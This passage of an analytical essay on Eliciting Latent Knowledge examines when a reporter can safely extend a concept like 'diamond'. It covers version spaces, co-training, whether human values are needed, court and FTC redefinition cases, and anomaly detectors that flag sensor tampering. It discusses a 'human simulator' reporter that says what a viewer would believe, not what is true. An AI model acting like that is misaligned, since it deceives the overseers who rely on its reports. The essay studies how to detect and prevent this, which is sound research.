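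Coverage figures like these offer little reassurance about a reporter, because its labels come only from the easy set. It might answer 99% of easy cases and none of the others. The guarantee against error is much more robust. If the true rule is in the class, the guarantee holds for every case, so a planner could search every possible plan without finding a wrong YES. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) extends reliable learning to adversarial attacks and to cases from a different source than the training data. It proves strong results for several kinds of learner, including linear classifiers under a family of distributions that contains the Gaussian.

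### Why another round adds nothing

The closure of a set of labels, for a given class of hypotheses, contains every case to which all hypotheses in the version space give the same label, along with that label. Suppose the engineers add these labeled cases to their training data and start again, as in the write-up's procedure.

Let V be the original version space. Extra labels can only eliminate hypotheses, so the new version space contains nothing outside V. Every hypothesis in V fits the original labels, and it also fits the new ones because the engineers added only answers on which all of V agreed. So no hypothesis is eliminated, the new version space is V, and its hypotheses agree on exactly the same cases as before.

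In the threshold example, the engineers would add a YES for each case from 71 to 100. A YES at 85 rules out thresholds above 85, but the YES at 70 had already ruled those out. Thresholds 41 to 70 are still possible, so cases 41 to 69 are still undecided. The proof works for any class of hypotheses and any amount of computing power, and it still holds if the engineers add only the YES answers.

A weak method might still take several rounds to reach the closure. For example, a reporter might be able to label a case YES only if it is within ten places of a known YES. It would label 71 to 80 in the first round, 81 to 90 in the second and 91 to 100 in the third, after which it could not safely add any more. Each of these rounds gives a conservative and helpful boundary, and the system appears to be learning, but a better reporter would have labelled all thirty cases at once.

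The write-up seems to allow a fourth round, because it assumes that the engineers can find another useful predictor as long as any true YES is missing. This assumption gives the identifier information that the labels do not. If a predictor does useful computation relative to the enlarged easy set, some case between 41 and 69 must be a true YES. The threshold can then be no higher than 69, so case 69 is a YES. In the next round, another suitable predictor would show that case 68 is a YES too. If the true threshold is 50, the identifier would find it exactly after twenty such rounds, and the engineers could not then find another useful predictor.

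No one labels anything during those twenty rounds, yet each round provides a fact about the concept, which is that another YES remains. The engineers would have to know this to promise that their new predictor was suitable. A commenter who thought the premise too strong said it required either information from nowhere or an easy set and training setup that already contained everything about the full set of cases. In this example, the missing information comes from the setup.

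### What the assumption contributes

The engineers could also settle more cases by assuming more about the concept. The table shows which cases the same two labels, YES at 70 and NO at 40, settle under each of four assumptions.

| Assumption about the YES cases | Hypotheses left | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|
| Any set of numbers | 2⁹⁹ | 2 |
| One unbroken range of numbers | 930 | 42 |
| Everything from a threshold upwards | 30 | 72 |
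| The same, with a threshold that is a multiple of 20 | 1 | 101 |

Without an assumption about how the YES cases are arranged, the labels settle only the labelled cases. For any other case, half the hypotheses that fit the labels give YES and half give NO. Suppose cases are numbered from 0 to 100, with 40 labelled NO and 70 labelled YES. If the YES cases form an unbroken range, cases 0 to 39 must also be NO. But the range could contain only 70 or run from 41 to 100, so the labels settle 40 new cases as NO and none as YES. No reporter could therefore be sure of being both conservative and helpful.

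If the threshold is a multiple of 20, it must be 60, so two labels are enough to classify every case. A learner that started with the wider class of thresholds could not have reached this result by relabelling its own answers, because the extra information came entirely from the assumption.

The assumption must also be true. If the real threshold is 65, the reporter will wrongly answer YES to cases 60 to 64, even though every hypothesis that fits the labels gives the same answers. A third label, NO at 62, could expose the mistake, because no multiple of 20 fits all three labels. But a person would have to label case 62, and the engineers wanted a reporter because people can't label the difficult cases. Rivest and Sloan note that induction, unlike deduction, never makes a learner completely certain, because a counterexample may always turn up. Their learner's guarantee is deductive only if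 one accepts the class of formulas it starts with.

Real concepts rarely have a numbered scale, so engineers need other ways to limit the hypotheses. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) uses a Lipschitz condition, which limits how quickly a function can change between cases. Whatever condition engineers choose, they have to justify applying it to unlabelled situations.

### The dispute about information

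In the forum discussion, one commenter objected that the repeated procedure would have to create information out of nothing, since every YES it found would already have to follow from the initial training set. Another appealed to the conservation of expected evidence, a law of probability which implies that someone who has already drawn the best conclusions from some data can't expect to improve them by studying examples generated from those conclusions.

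In the threshold example, suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the 30 remaining thresholds. Fifteen of them make case 55 a YES, so the probability of YES is one half. If the learner labels the case by tossing a coin and then treats the result as a human label, it rules out half the thresholds and assigns that label a probability of 1, even though the label has only an even chance of being correct.

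A co-author agreed that no scheme could do better than an optimal Bayesian update, which adjusts the probability of every hypothesis to take full account of the evidence. But nobody had shown how much information the original labels contain. If they contain enough to settle every case, the rounds could be "a series of computational steps towards a single Bayes update", since no single round has to use all the information.

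The reply is correct, and the three rounds that label cases 71 to 100 are a small example of it. But it leaves iteration with no special role in the argument. A sufficiently powerful learner could answer, in the first round, any unfamiliar case that the labels and assumptions settle, and more rounds wouldn't help with the others. The puzzle of whether people's answers about ordinary diamonds could settle what counts as a diamond under new physics existed before anyone proposed iteration.

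In general, an ordinary classifier may do much worse than an optimal update, although the first commenter doubted this. Rivest and Sloan cite strong evidence, based on a widely held assumption in cryptography, that no efficient method can learn every Boolean formula of reasonable size from examples, even approximately. The labels may therefore determine an answer that no practical learner can find. Breaking the task into lessons, as Rivest and Sloan do, can help, but their learner gets new labels for each lesson. Their result therefore doesn't show that a learner could match an optimal update by training on its own answers.

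### Two settings with the same labels

A commenter who criticised the iteration suggested a more direct argument, which uses two settings that give the learner the same labelled cases and other information but differ in the right answer to some new case. A safe learner can't answer YES to that case in either setting, because it would give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. El-Yaniv and Wiener use the same reasoning to prove that an error-free learner can classify only the cases on which all hypotheses in the version space agree.

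The co-author replied that this would make statistical learning impossible too. Someone labeling pictures of cats and dogs might always have meant some other distinction that fits the same pictures, "but in practice it's not like that".

The objection doesn't have this consequence, because ordinary statistical learning guarantees only that errors will probably be rare on cases like those in the training data. This guarantee can hold even though another hypothesis fits the labels equally well. On the two arcs, an ordinary learner succeeds, while an error-free learner can answer almost nothing. The argument from two settings applies only to error-free learners, the kind the write-up describes.

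The co-author has a point that the argument should count only settings we have reason to take seriously. Otherwise, one could always invent a second setting in which "diamond" means something different in exactly one unlabelled case, and an error-free learner could never answer anything that a person had not already labelled. The matter and history readings of "the same diamond" should count, and they disagree about the reassembled stone. A better predictor wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because the two settings can contain exactly the same atoms and differ only in what the owner meant.

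More information from the predictor does help when the settings differ in their physical facts. For example, a version space might contain only the direct translator, which reports where the diamond is, and the human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. After perfect tampering they disagree, so the reporter declines to answer. If a complicated plan keeps the diamond safe and the video shows it, both answer YES, and the reporter can approve the plan without engineers having to find out which of the two is the direct translator.

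This would solve the owner's problem if the class were that small, but a class broad enough to be sure of containing the direct translator would probably also contain many variants of it. One might match it except that it gives NO whenever actuators 3 and 7 move together. If no labelled case includes that combination, the labels cannot rule this variant out, and no plan that uses the combination can get a YES. Engineers can discard such variants only by obtaining more labels or by assuming that the true rule has no such exceptions.

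### Stopping at the closure

Another commenter suggested that a set of training examples has some sort of closure, within which a reporter is guaranteed not to extend the concept too far. Under "some fairly weak assumptions", the extension would stop at this closure, before covering every case. The commenter's simplest example of what falls inside it was a direct logical consequence of the training data.

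The version space makes this suggestion precise. A reporter that follows the unanimity rule doesn't need a separate stopping test, because it stops when the surviving hypotheses disagree. With fixed data and a fixed class of hypotheses, we should expect the "knowledge closure" point that would surprise Flint and co-authors, and the thresholds reach it with 29 cases left.

The difficulty is that "fairly weak assumptions" rule out few hypotheses, so the closure is safe but small. With no assumptions beyond the labels, the closure contains only the labelled cases. A closure large enough to include clever new ways of protecting a diamond requires stronger assumptions, and the engineers would need to know that these remained true in situations they had not examined.

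### New sensors and unlabelled cases

The proof that repetition adds nothing assumes that engineers bring in no new evidence between rounds. Flint and co-authors propose training new predictors on different sensors and prediction tasks, which could provide new evidence. Even unlabelled recordings can narrow down a concept if engineers know how two data sources are related.

Suppose that a camera and a scale each give every case a reading from 0 to 100. The engineers assume that each instrument has its own threshold and that the two thresholds always give the same answer. They then record four cases:

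| Case | Camera | Scale | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | YES |
| B | 40 | 10 | NO |
| C | 75 | 30 | None |
| D | 50 | 35 | None |

The labels on A and B place the camera's threshold between 41 and 70 and the scale's between 11 and 60. The camera reading for C is above 70, so C must be a YES, and the scale's threshold is therefore at most 30. That makes D a YES, because its scale reading is 35, so the camera's threshold is at most 50. Although nobody labelled C or D, they reduce the number of possible camera thresholds from 30 to 10.

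This is consistent with the proof because C and D are new observations, which eliminate pairs of thresholds that would contradict each other. Once the engineers have used all their recordings, further relabelling again adds nothing. The gain also depends on the assumption that the instruments never give conflicting results. If a thief has hung a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, the camera may show 75 with no diamond present, and the engineers will draw a false conclusion about the scale.

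Co-training spreads labels between its two learners in the same way, as long as the positive cases meet the expansion condition of Balcan and colleagues. That condition sets a minimum, scaled by a constant ε, on the share of positive cases that one learner can label for the other.

Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with data that fall into clusters. Each cluster in the first view is linked to only three clusters in the second, and the learners give every point in a cluster the same label. One labelled example therefore determines the label of its whole cluster, then of the linked clusters in the other view, then of the clusters linked to those. If the clusters are well connected, the labels reach all the positive ones. If the positive clusters form two equal groups with no links between them, a label in one group can never reach the other. When both learners are confident about all of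 the first group and none of the second, neither can give the other a new label, and the condition fails for every positive ε.

The second view can be very similar to the first. In another of the paper's examples, both views are points in a d-dimensional box, and the second is a copy of the first with one randomly chosen coordinate redrawn. This is enough for expansion with ε on the order of 1/d. If the views are instead independent given the label, even a small confident set in one view can train the other learner to recognize almost all the positive cases in a single round.

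Repeated rounds of labelling can reduce accuracy if the two views sometimes disagree. Balcan and colleagues modelled this in a simplified setting where the positive and negative regions expand at the same rate and a small share of the links between views connect cases with opposite labels. At first, the number of correctly labelled positives grows exponentially, while the share of the learners' labels that are correct falls only linearly. Once the learners have covered most of the positives, errors continue to spread through the negatives and accuracy can drop quickly, so high accuracy in early rounds doesn't show that later rounds will be accurate. Simulations on artificial networks broadly matched the model's predictions.

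More recent work uses expansion to study how a model can outperform the source of its training labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) generalizes earlier co-training results and gives conditions under which a model corrects some of its labeller's mistakes and performs well on cases the labeller left unlabelled. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces part of the improvement to examples that contain overlapping patterns, from which the stronger model can learn. These theories help explain why training on a machine's own labels can work well in practice, but they concern a model's error rate and do not guarantee that it will never wrongly answer YES.

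In the vault, cameras and scales can link one familiar robbery to another, but not to a case where the diamond's physics has changed if every recording predates the change. The labels then cover only familiar cases. To extend them, engineers would need a further assumption about what "diamond" means, which may itself depend on what people value.

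## The argument that knowing where to stop requires human values

Flint and co-authors believe that people extend even a plain word like "diamond" according to what they are trying to achieve. They argue that an identifier must therefore know something about those aims, both to extend the word correctly and to recognise where to stop. If they are right, a reporter can't avoid needing this knowledge by leaving the strange cases unanswered.

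### The argument in steps

Robert Miles published the core of the idea in the days before the write-up appeared. He posted it in *Robert Miles's Shortform* (2022), under the heading "Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values", after conversations with Flint, John Wentworth and Adam Shimi. His note and the write-up together give this argument:

1. People's concepts track only a few of the distinctions in the world, and some new situations don't fit them.
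2. When people meet such a situation, they revise their concepts.
3. More than one revision fits the facts.
4. People choose among the revisions according to their goals.
5. The identifier's training data contain only answers to factual questions, and so nothing about those goals.
6. An identifier that extends a concept to every situation must make the choices people would make, which requires knowledge of their goals.
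7. An identifier that stops before the strange situations must recognise them. People have most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves their goals, so this requires knowledge of their goals too.
8. Either way, a safe identifier would know something about people's goals that its data never contained.

Flint and co-authors leave the last step of the argument as a question about where the information could have come from. Miles claims more bluntly that nobody can extrapolate human concepts to situations far from the training data using only objective questions. He argues that even perfect knowledge of people's present concepts would not be enough, because it doesn't include how people will change them.

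His note concerns only the extension of concepts. The claim about stopping comes from the write-up and needs its own defence, because recognising that a concept has several possible extensions is a different task from picking the one people would prefer.

Charlie Steiner, replying to Miles, saw the same pattern in the more abstract study of "logical counterfactuals", which are claims about what would follow if some logical fact were different. Researchers had hoped to define them using logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Steiner thought that people mostly want logical counterfactuals for planning, and that a good definition therefore has to take into account what the planner wants.

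### The pilot from abroad

The write-up's example comes from a paragliding event where people distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots for legal and practical reasons. Which group any pilot belonged to was a matter of fact. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The group had several reasonable ways to fit the newcomer in and chose one according to their goals. Flint and co-authors stress that the group made a choice, even though it was an easy one.

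The story illustrates steps 3 and 4, but the word "licensed" didn't need to change its meaning. The visitor had no legal licence, and a reporter could have given that answer without information about anyone's goals. The group had to decide how to treat a skilled pilot without a licence, and ELK leaves that kind of decision to people. The difficulty affects the reporter only if someone asks it a question whose answer implicitly depends on the decision, such as "Is this one of our qualified pilots?"

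Flint and co-authors accept that people can often escape trouble by replacing a high-level concept with more basic ones, but they doubt whether anyone can continue until no concept could ever fail. They note that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried in *The Logical Structure of the World* to express all of philosophy and science in a language of precise sensory experience, and that this proved difficult. A licence, for instance, is a document that some authority issued, and in a strange enough case it could be unclear what counts as the authority. But the engineers only need words that hold for every plan the planner can propose.

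### The mirrored dog and the mirrored diamond

In the forum discussion, a co-author gave an example in which the person asking doesn't know there is anything to decide. A robot is to operate on somebody's pet dog, and one possible plan would turn the dog's whole body into its mirror image. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, as gloves do, and an animal's digestive enzymes work on only one of the two. The mirrored dog would have mirrored enzymes, so according to the co-author, it could not live on any food now on Earth and would starve.

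The co-author then supposed that the person labeling the training data has never heard of molecular handedness. The operation would seem to have gone well, but the dog would die a few days later, and an autopsy would find nothing wrong with its organs. Asking whether the dog would be able to eat could have exposed the plan, but someone would have had to think of that question. If the owner asks only "Is the dog healthy?", the system should not extend "healthy" to this case.

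Yet the system should answer without hesitation if the surgeon has only moved the dog or turned it around. Translation, rotation and reflection are all simple geometrical operations, and the co-author asked how a system could tell that only reflection is dangerous. Reflection is also harmless in some cases. If a plan mirrored the diamond in the vault, the owner would say that his diamond was still there. The co-author's explanation was that reflection affects what we value in a dog but not in a diamond.

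The two cases also differ physically, because a diamond crystal is its own mirror image. The crystal is made of repeating cubes, with carbon atoms at the corners of each cube and at the centres of its faces. The remaining atoms form the same pattern, shifted by a quarter of the cube's edge along each of the three axes. Reflecting the crystal in a plane that runs diagonally through the cube swaps two of each atom's three coordinates. The swap preserves the pattern of corners and face centres, and it preserves the shift because the shift is equal along all three axes. Every atom therefore lands where there was already an atom.

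Reflecting a cut stone would move any flaw on one side or irregularity in its outline, but the material would stay the same. Reflecting the dog would replace most of its important molecules with different ones. A system with knowledge of chemistry could therefore treat the two plans differently without reference to anyone's values.

This doesn't show that chemistry can replace values in general. Quartz, unlike diamond, occurs naturally as both left-handed and right-handed crystals. Suppose a plan would turn an amethyst, which is purple quartz, into its mirror image. A system that rejects any change of handedness would reject this plan, although someone who wears the amethyst as a brooch would lose nothing. An optician might object to the change, because the two kinds of quartz rotate polarised light in opposite directions. Whether the crystal is as good as it was therefore depends on what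 its owner wants it for, as well as on the physical change.

The system can therefore find a physical difference without human values, but it needs them to decide whether the difference matters. A system that only has to be safe could refuse to answer for both mirrored quartz and mirrored dogs. It would then reject a harmless plan for the brooch but still satisfy the safety guarantee.

Some of the dog example's force also comes from the word "healthy", which is closer to a judgment than "in the vault" is. If the owner asked whether the mirrored dog's heart was beating, the answer would be clear. Whether the dog is healthy may have no settled answer. A sound dog in an empty kennel will also starve, but nobody would call it unhealthy on its first day there, and one could likewise call the mirrored dog a healthy animal in an environment that can't feed it. The commenter whom the co-author was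 answering thought the case was unclear. If so, the strict guarantee forbids a YES whatever the owner values, though the system would still have to recognise that the case was unclear.

### What the easy answers reveal

Another commenter attacked step 5, the claim that the training data contain nothing about people's goals. Presumably the data did teach the system something about them, the commenter said, and used the paragliding event to show how. Suppose the organisers have labelled each pilot according to whether he may fly alone. Every pilot with a YES has both a licence and experience, and every pilot with a NO has neither. Four rules based on these two features fit all the labels:

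| Rule for flying alone | Both | Neither | Experience only | Licence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must have a licence | YES | NO | NO | YES |
| Must have experience | YES | NO | YES | NO |
| Must have both | YES | NO | NO | NO |
| Must have at least one | YES | NO | YES | YES |

The visitor has experience but no licence, and the rules disagree, two against two. The labels don't show which rule the organisers would choose, but everyone labelled so far has had both or neither. The commenter thought a system ought to be able to notice this and refuse to judge anyone who has one without the other. It could do so without knowing why people care about licences.

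The commenter admitted that the system needs some assumptions about which features are worth considering. If the pilots labelled NO happened to be called John, Sarah and Kelly, a rule based on their names would fit the labels too. The system therefore needs to prefer features such as experience to features such as names, and it would have to get this preference from the engineers or from other data.

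The co-author agreed that noticing unfamiliar cases, or out-of-distribution detection, was the right aim, but thought it still required human values. A system should treat a diamond as familiar even if no training example showed its exact position. It should perhaps treat a mirrored diamond as familiar too, but not a mirrored patient. The co-author concluded that engineers want the system to notice cases that are unfamiliar "with respect to our values".

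Some of this information is in the labels, though. If people answer YES for diamonds on every shelf of the vault, their labels show that the shelf doesn't matter. Labels for dogs can show more. Some dogs have a diseased pancreas that produces too few enzymes, so they eat eagerly and still waste away. Once a vet labels such dogs unhealthy, the labels exclude any rule that counts every dog with a good appetite as healthy, and favour rules that require a healthy dog to be able to live on what it eats. A predictor that models digestion could connect these dogs with the mirrored dog, even though the vet had never heard of molecular handedness.

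Step 5 is therefore too strong. People's goals have already shaped the words they use, so every correct answer contains some information about that influence, even when the question is not about values. Step 5 assumes that such answers contain no information about values.

This objection is weaker against Miles's version of the claim, which is only that present concepts don't determine later revisions. Two paragliding clubs could have identical records even though one requires licences because it fears accidents and the other because its insurer insists. The first might let the visitor fly and the second might not. No system could tell from the records alone which club it was working for, so it could not safely answer for either.

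But the system could decline to answer for both clubs. The claim that human values are needed is weaker for stopping than for extending the rule, because a system must know which club it is dealing with to extend the rule, but to stop it only has to see that the records fit more than one rule. The clubs' goals would settle the visitor's case, though the system can recognise that the case is unsettled without knowing them.

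Flint and co-authors would reply that the system must recognise the cases in which people would want to revise their concepts, and that these cases depend on people's goals. Some of these cases do, but people also revise concepts when they learn that the world is different from what they thought. In the write-up's own example, biologists adjusted the boundaries between species as they came to understand genetics and natural selection. A system that models the world better than its users do could foresee some of these revisions from the facts alone.

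The system can also stop well short of the doubtful cases, as with the diamond that turns to dust step by step, so it does not have to find exactly the cases in which people would revise a concept. It would need to know precisely which cases people's concepts settle only if it had to answer all of those cases and no others.

Stopping early also has difficulties. The engineers could forbid the system from answering questions about anything that a plan has mirrored, but the co-author pointed out that someone would think of another transformation with the same effect. The engineers would need a more general rule and have to justify the claim that it stops the system early enough.

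### How much knowledge of values

Flint and co-authors write that extending a concept to deeply unfamiliar situations requires "an intimate understanding of our values". The argument supports some readings of this phrase better than others. The phrase could mean a full account of what people want, knowledge of which features matter for one concept, or knowledge of how bad one kind of error is compared with another.

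A full account of human values would cover, for example, how people weigh comfort against freedom and their own interests against those of strangers. A system that had one could judge plans by itself, so there would be little reason to build a reporter. None of the examples requires such an account. To classify the foreign pilot, the group had to know what it used licences for, but its opinions on most other subjects were irrelevant.

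The examples do support the claim that a system must identify which features matter for the concept it is extending. To apply "healthy" to a strange dog, it must take account of digestion and ignore coat colour. Nobody can give it a complete list of relevant features, because a labeller who has never heard of molecular handedness would not think to include it. The system would have to infer that handedness matters from the concept's purpose and the chemistry.

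A defender of the write-up could add that one purpose often depends on another. The vault's owner may want his diamond because he can sell it, because it belonged to his grandmother, or because his daughter hopes to wear it at her wedding, and an odd enough plan could satisfy some of these purposes and not others. The further a plan departs from ordinary life, the more of the owner's purposes the system may have to understand. So extending even one concept to every conceivable situation could plausibly require a lot of knowledge about what people want. It doesn't follow that a system needs such knowledge to take a modest step beyond the easy set.

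The relative severity of errors is also a matter of values, and every identifier needs information about it. Flint and co-authors ask where information about values could have come from if not from the dataset. Engineers supply this part of it in the specification, when they write a safety guarantee that forbids only the worse error.

### When regulators redefined "diamond"

A real change to the definition of "diamond" gives some evidence about how people revise a factual concept. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive selling, advises jewellers on how to describe their goods. According to Rapaport, a diamond-trade publisher, the FTC's definition used to begin "A diamond is a natural mineral" and specified essentially pure carbon with a certain crystal structure. The FTC dropped the word "natural" in its revised *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals,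 and Pewter Industries* (2018).

The FTC explained that when it first used the definition, in 1956, mined stones were the only diamonds on the market. Manufacturers had since learned to make diamonds in laboratories, with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties. The old definition listed two features, the material and its natural origin. All diamonds on the market in 1956 had both, but laboratory diamonds have only the material. The foreign pilot example similarly shows that licence and experience don't always go together.

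Both definitions were consistent with everything chemists knew about the stones, so the FTC could have kept "natural" and told sellers to find another word for the laboratory product. It issued the final version after publishing proposed changes, holding a national roundtable and considering public comments. The commissioners approved the revisions 5–0, and the FTC (2018) said it was removing marketing restrictions that were not needed to prevent deception.

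Companies also disagreed about what else sellers could call the stones. According to Rubel & Ménasché's *8 key changes the FTC made to the jewelry guides*, sellers of laboratory-grown diamonds wanted to use the word "cultured" by itself. The Diamond Producers Association and others objected that it would make buyers think of the organic process that produces pearls. The FTC allowed the word only with a further qualification. It also stopped recommending "synthetic" because the term was likely to confuse buyers, but did not ban it. National Jeweler quotes the FTC's reasoning that the evidence didn't show "synthetic" was deceptive in every instance, though a seller would deceive buyers by using it to imply that a competitor's laboratory-grown stone was not an actual diamond.

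These disputes support steps 3 and 4, since the facts about the stones were consistent with several descriptions and the FTC chose among them to serve a goal. But the goal was narrow, and the FTC had stated it publicly. Once it had decided to prevent deception, much of what remained was a factual question about how buyers would understand a word. To predict the outcome, a system would have needed to know the definition's purpose and how people shop for jewellery, but it would not have needed a general theory of what Americans want.

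In revising its definition, the FTC decided that a stone can be a diamond whatever its origin, but that buyers should still be told the origin. Sellers must state clearly that a laboratory-grown diamond is man-made, according to National Jeweler's *A quick review of the FTC's rules on lab-grown diamonds*, which adds that people had made too much of the deleted word.

Suppose a thief takes the mined diamond from the vault and leaves a laboratory-grown one of the same size. If the owner asks "Is there a diamond in the vault?", the answer is YES under the 2018 definition and NO under the old one. A reporter whose labels all came from mined diamonds could detect that this stone matches them in material but not in origin. That would be enough for it to withhold its YES, even without information about whether the owner or the FTC cared about origin. If it reported the two features separately, the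 owner would learn about the theft and could decide for himself whether the stone counts as a diamond.

### Elephants and the word "person"

"Person" is a harder test, because people disagree about the goals as well as the definition. In Hawaii, an advocacy group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, wants the Honolulu Zoo to send two elephants, Mari and Vaigai, to a sanctuary, and has asked the courts for a writ of habeas corpus on their behalf. In a habeas corpus case, a court examines whether someone is holding a person unlawfully.

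A trial court dismissed the petition in 2024, and the Hawaii Intermediate Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal on 28 January 2026. In its *Summary Disposition Order* (2026), the appeals court held that only "persons" can obtain the writ under state law, and that the plain meaning of the word doesn't include animals. It noted that a Hawaii court had reached a similar conclusion in 1980 about a dolphin.

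At this stage of a case, a court assumes that the facts in the petition are true, and the petition described elephants as autonomous and extraordinarily complex. The judges therefore did not base their decision on doubts about the elephants' minds. Two of the three wrote separately that they did not dispute the evolving understanding of elephants as intelligent creatures, but they thought that Mari and Vaigai were plainly not persons and that the group should take its request to the legislature. The two sides could agree on all the facts about elephants and still disagree about whether the word "person" applied to them.

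If these judges are right, ordinary usage already settled whether "person" covers elephants, and a reporter that had learned that usage could have given the answer without knowing anything about values. The petitioners don't accept that usage should decide the matter. Davis, in *Our Case for Elephant Rights in Hawai‘i Continues*, presents the case as a way for judge-made law to respond to advances in the science of animals. A Harvard law professor and Athar Minallah, a former justice of Pakistan's Supreme Court, similarly argue in the Los Angeles Times' *Why captive elephants deserve their day in court* (2026) that judges must develop this law to keep up with evolving knowledge and the demands of justice. A good predictor might supply the evolving knowledge, but it could not determine what justice demands.

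Courts in other states have openly considered what would follow from a wider definition. The Swaddle's *A Zoo Elephant Named ‘Happy’ Is Not a Legal Person* reports that the majority in a New York case worried it would call into question pet ownership and the use of service animals. Colorado's Supreme Court ruled that elephants could not use the writ, however sophisticated their minds. Merrill's *Elephants denied ‘personhood’ must sue to leave Colorado zoo* reports that the court added that one would expect lawmakers to make such a monumental change explicit. To predict these rulings, a system would have to know what consequences the judges expected, how much they minded them, and who they thought was entitled to decide.

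A Michigan court faced a similar question about where to stop when it rejected a petition for seven chimpanzees in October 2025. *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another "Personhood" Case* (Simpson, 2025) quotes the court's remark that an exception for intelligent animals "has no natural stopping point". Intelligence varies by degrees across many species, so the facts don't show where personhood should end. Being human gives a much clearer line, but it can't be the only criterion, since the law also treats corporations as persons. The court also tied personhood to the human capacity to give up some liberty in return for the protection of the law, but infants can't make that exchange either.

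This supports a distinction between extending a concept and leaving it unchanged. To include elephants but exclude insects, judges must decide what matters about a mind and how much of it is enough. They can keep the existing boundary without answering those questions, though they still need a reason to keep it.

The Supreme Court of Hawaii agreed on 10 June to review the case (*Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari*, 2026) and heard arguments on 9 November. Justice Sabrina McKenna warned of a "slippery slope" and said that the court would have to set "some sort of reasonable parameters" if it extended the writ, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*. She also asked about octopuses, reptiles and insects, according to Antena 3's *Elefanții Mari si Vaigai au ajuns la Curtea Supremă* (2026), which cites the New York Times.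 Justice Todd Eddins asked whether an intelligent alien in captivity, such as the Great Gazoo from *The Flintstones*, could seek release. The court had not announced a decision when these reports appeared. A ruling for the elephants would not by itself free them, because the court is deciding only whether they can use the writ.

The justices could see that octopuses and aliens raised a question before they had decided how to answer it. A reporter might likewise flag a case in which only some of the features that usually go together are present. But the justices couldn't avoid the decision by declining to answer, because the elephants would then stay in the zoo. If elephants are entitled to the writ, a mistaken NO denies them a hearing, and so does giving no answer. The write-up's guarantee tolerates a wrong NO, so anyone who used it to decide who may ask a court for release would be judging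 which mistake is worse.

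## Stopping rules that do not consult human values

A reporter for the vault can decline to answer more easily than a court can, but it still needs a rule for when to decline. Flint and co-authors think a hard-coded outer limit isn't enough. They want an account of what would make an identifier stop even when the predictor's trace contains an excellent candidate for the concept. An engineer could try to base such a rule on how far a case is from familiar ones, on why the predictor forecasts what it does, or on whether any good model of the situation would share the concept. Alternatively, the system could generate several ways to extend the concept and let a person choose.

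### Distance from familiar cases

Out-of-distribution detection compares each new case with a collection of familiar ones and gives it a score for how unusual it is. If the score is above a threshold, the reporter doesn't answer. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance. Engineers describe each case by a list of numbers x, such as the activations of a network's neurons. From the familiar cases they calculate the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The distance is then

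√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

If the numbers vary independently, the formula divides each deviation by that number's standard deviation, a measure of its usual spread, before combining them. Suppose that among familiar cases the standard deviation is 50 centimetres for the diamond's position and 0.01 grams for its weight on the vault's scale. A stone 60 centimetres from the average position is 1.2 standard deviations out, which is ordinary. A stone 0.1 grams lighter than average is 10 standard deviations out, so the detector flags it without anyone having to specify that weight matters more than position.

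This partly answers the co-author who wanted detection "with respect to our values", because the spread of the familiar cases reflects what people treat as harmless. But a feature may have stayed constant by accident. If the vault's walls have always been grey, a coat of white paint could score as badly as a missing diamond. The detector can also miss an important difference, because a difference that doesn't show up in x can't affect the score.

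The commenter who had suggested this kind of detection pointed to GANs, networks that generate new pictures of faces and seem never to produce anything else. Another commenter replied that a model that generates faces well can still be bad at recognising them. The probability a model gives an image may be a poor measure of how familiar the image is, because random noise accounts for most of the reduction in a photograph's probability. A smooth picture of something else might therefore score higher than a real face.

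Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested distance scores and similar methods on the internals of language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. The main detectors learned only from easy questions with correct answers, then had to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart on hard questions. The design comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which applied the Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of simple probes in each layer of a model.

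In the original version, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every faulty one contained Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging any unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues used more names, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance did the same or worse on all but one task. The commenter on the paragliding example had worried about the same mistake, a rule that identifies pilots by their names.

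The experiment scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random anomalous case as more unusual than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average across detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for five arithmetic tasks but between 0.41 and 0.53 for five other tasks. Llama had not learned the faulty behaviour on three of the latter five, so there was little to detect. But Llama and the other model, Mistral 7B, had both learned it when judging whether a text was positive or negative, and the detectors still averaged only 0.53 on Llama and 0.49 on Mistral. No detector worked well across all models and tasks.

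### The same appearance for a different reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 follow-up to the ELK report, describes a way to look for cases that the predictor handles unusually. Such a case may look ordinary, and a strange-looking case can pass if the predictor handles it normally.

The engineers begin with recordings in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does stay there. They look for an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces this appearance. For example, the predictor may model light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, which makes each frame look like the one before. When a new plan also produces a video of a safe diamond, the engineers check whether the same explanation applies. If a thief swaps the stone for a fake between two frames, the video doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because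 the arrangement of atoms was not stable.

ARC extends this to a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. Atoms in a crystal normally stay where they are because the forces on them can withstand small disturbances. Here the disturbance was enormous, and the arrangement survived only because somebody engineered it to. ARC adds that if a thief could keep the diamond appearing on camera for the normal reason, one could plausibly define what he did as not stealing it.

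Some of the familiar recordings may include tampering that nobody noticed. The engineers therefore choose a number ε that they believe is larger than the share of such cases. Suppose the diamond appears safe in the recordings for four separate reasons:

| Reason | Share of recordings |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 95% |
| A guard stops the thief | 4% |
| An alarm scares the thief away | 0.9% |
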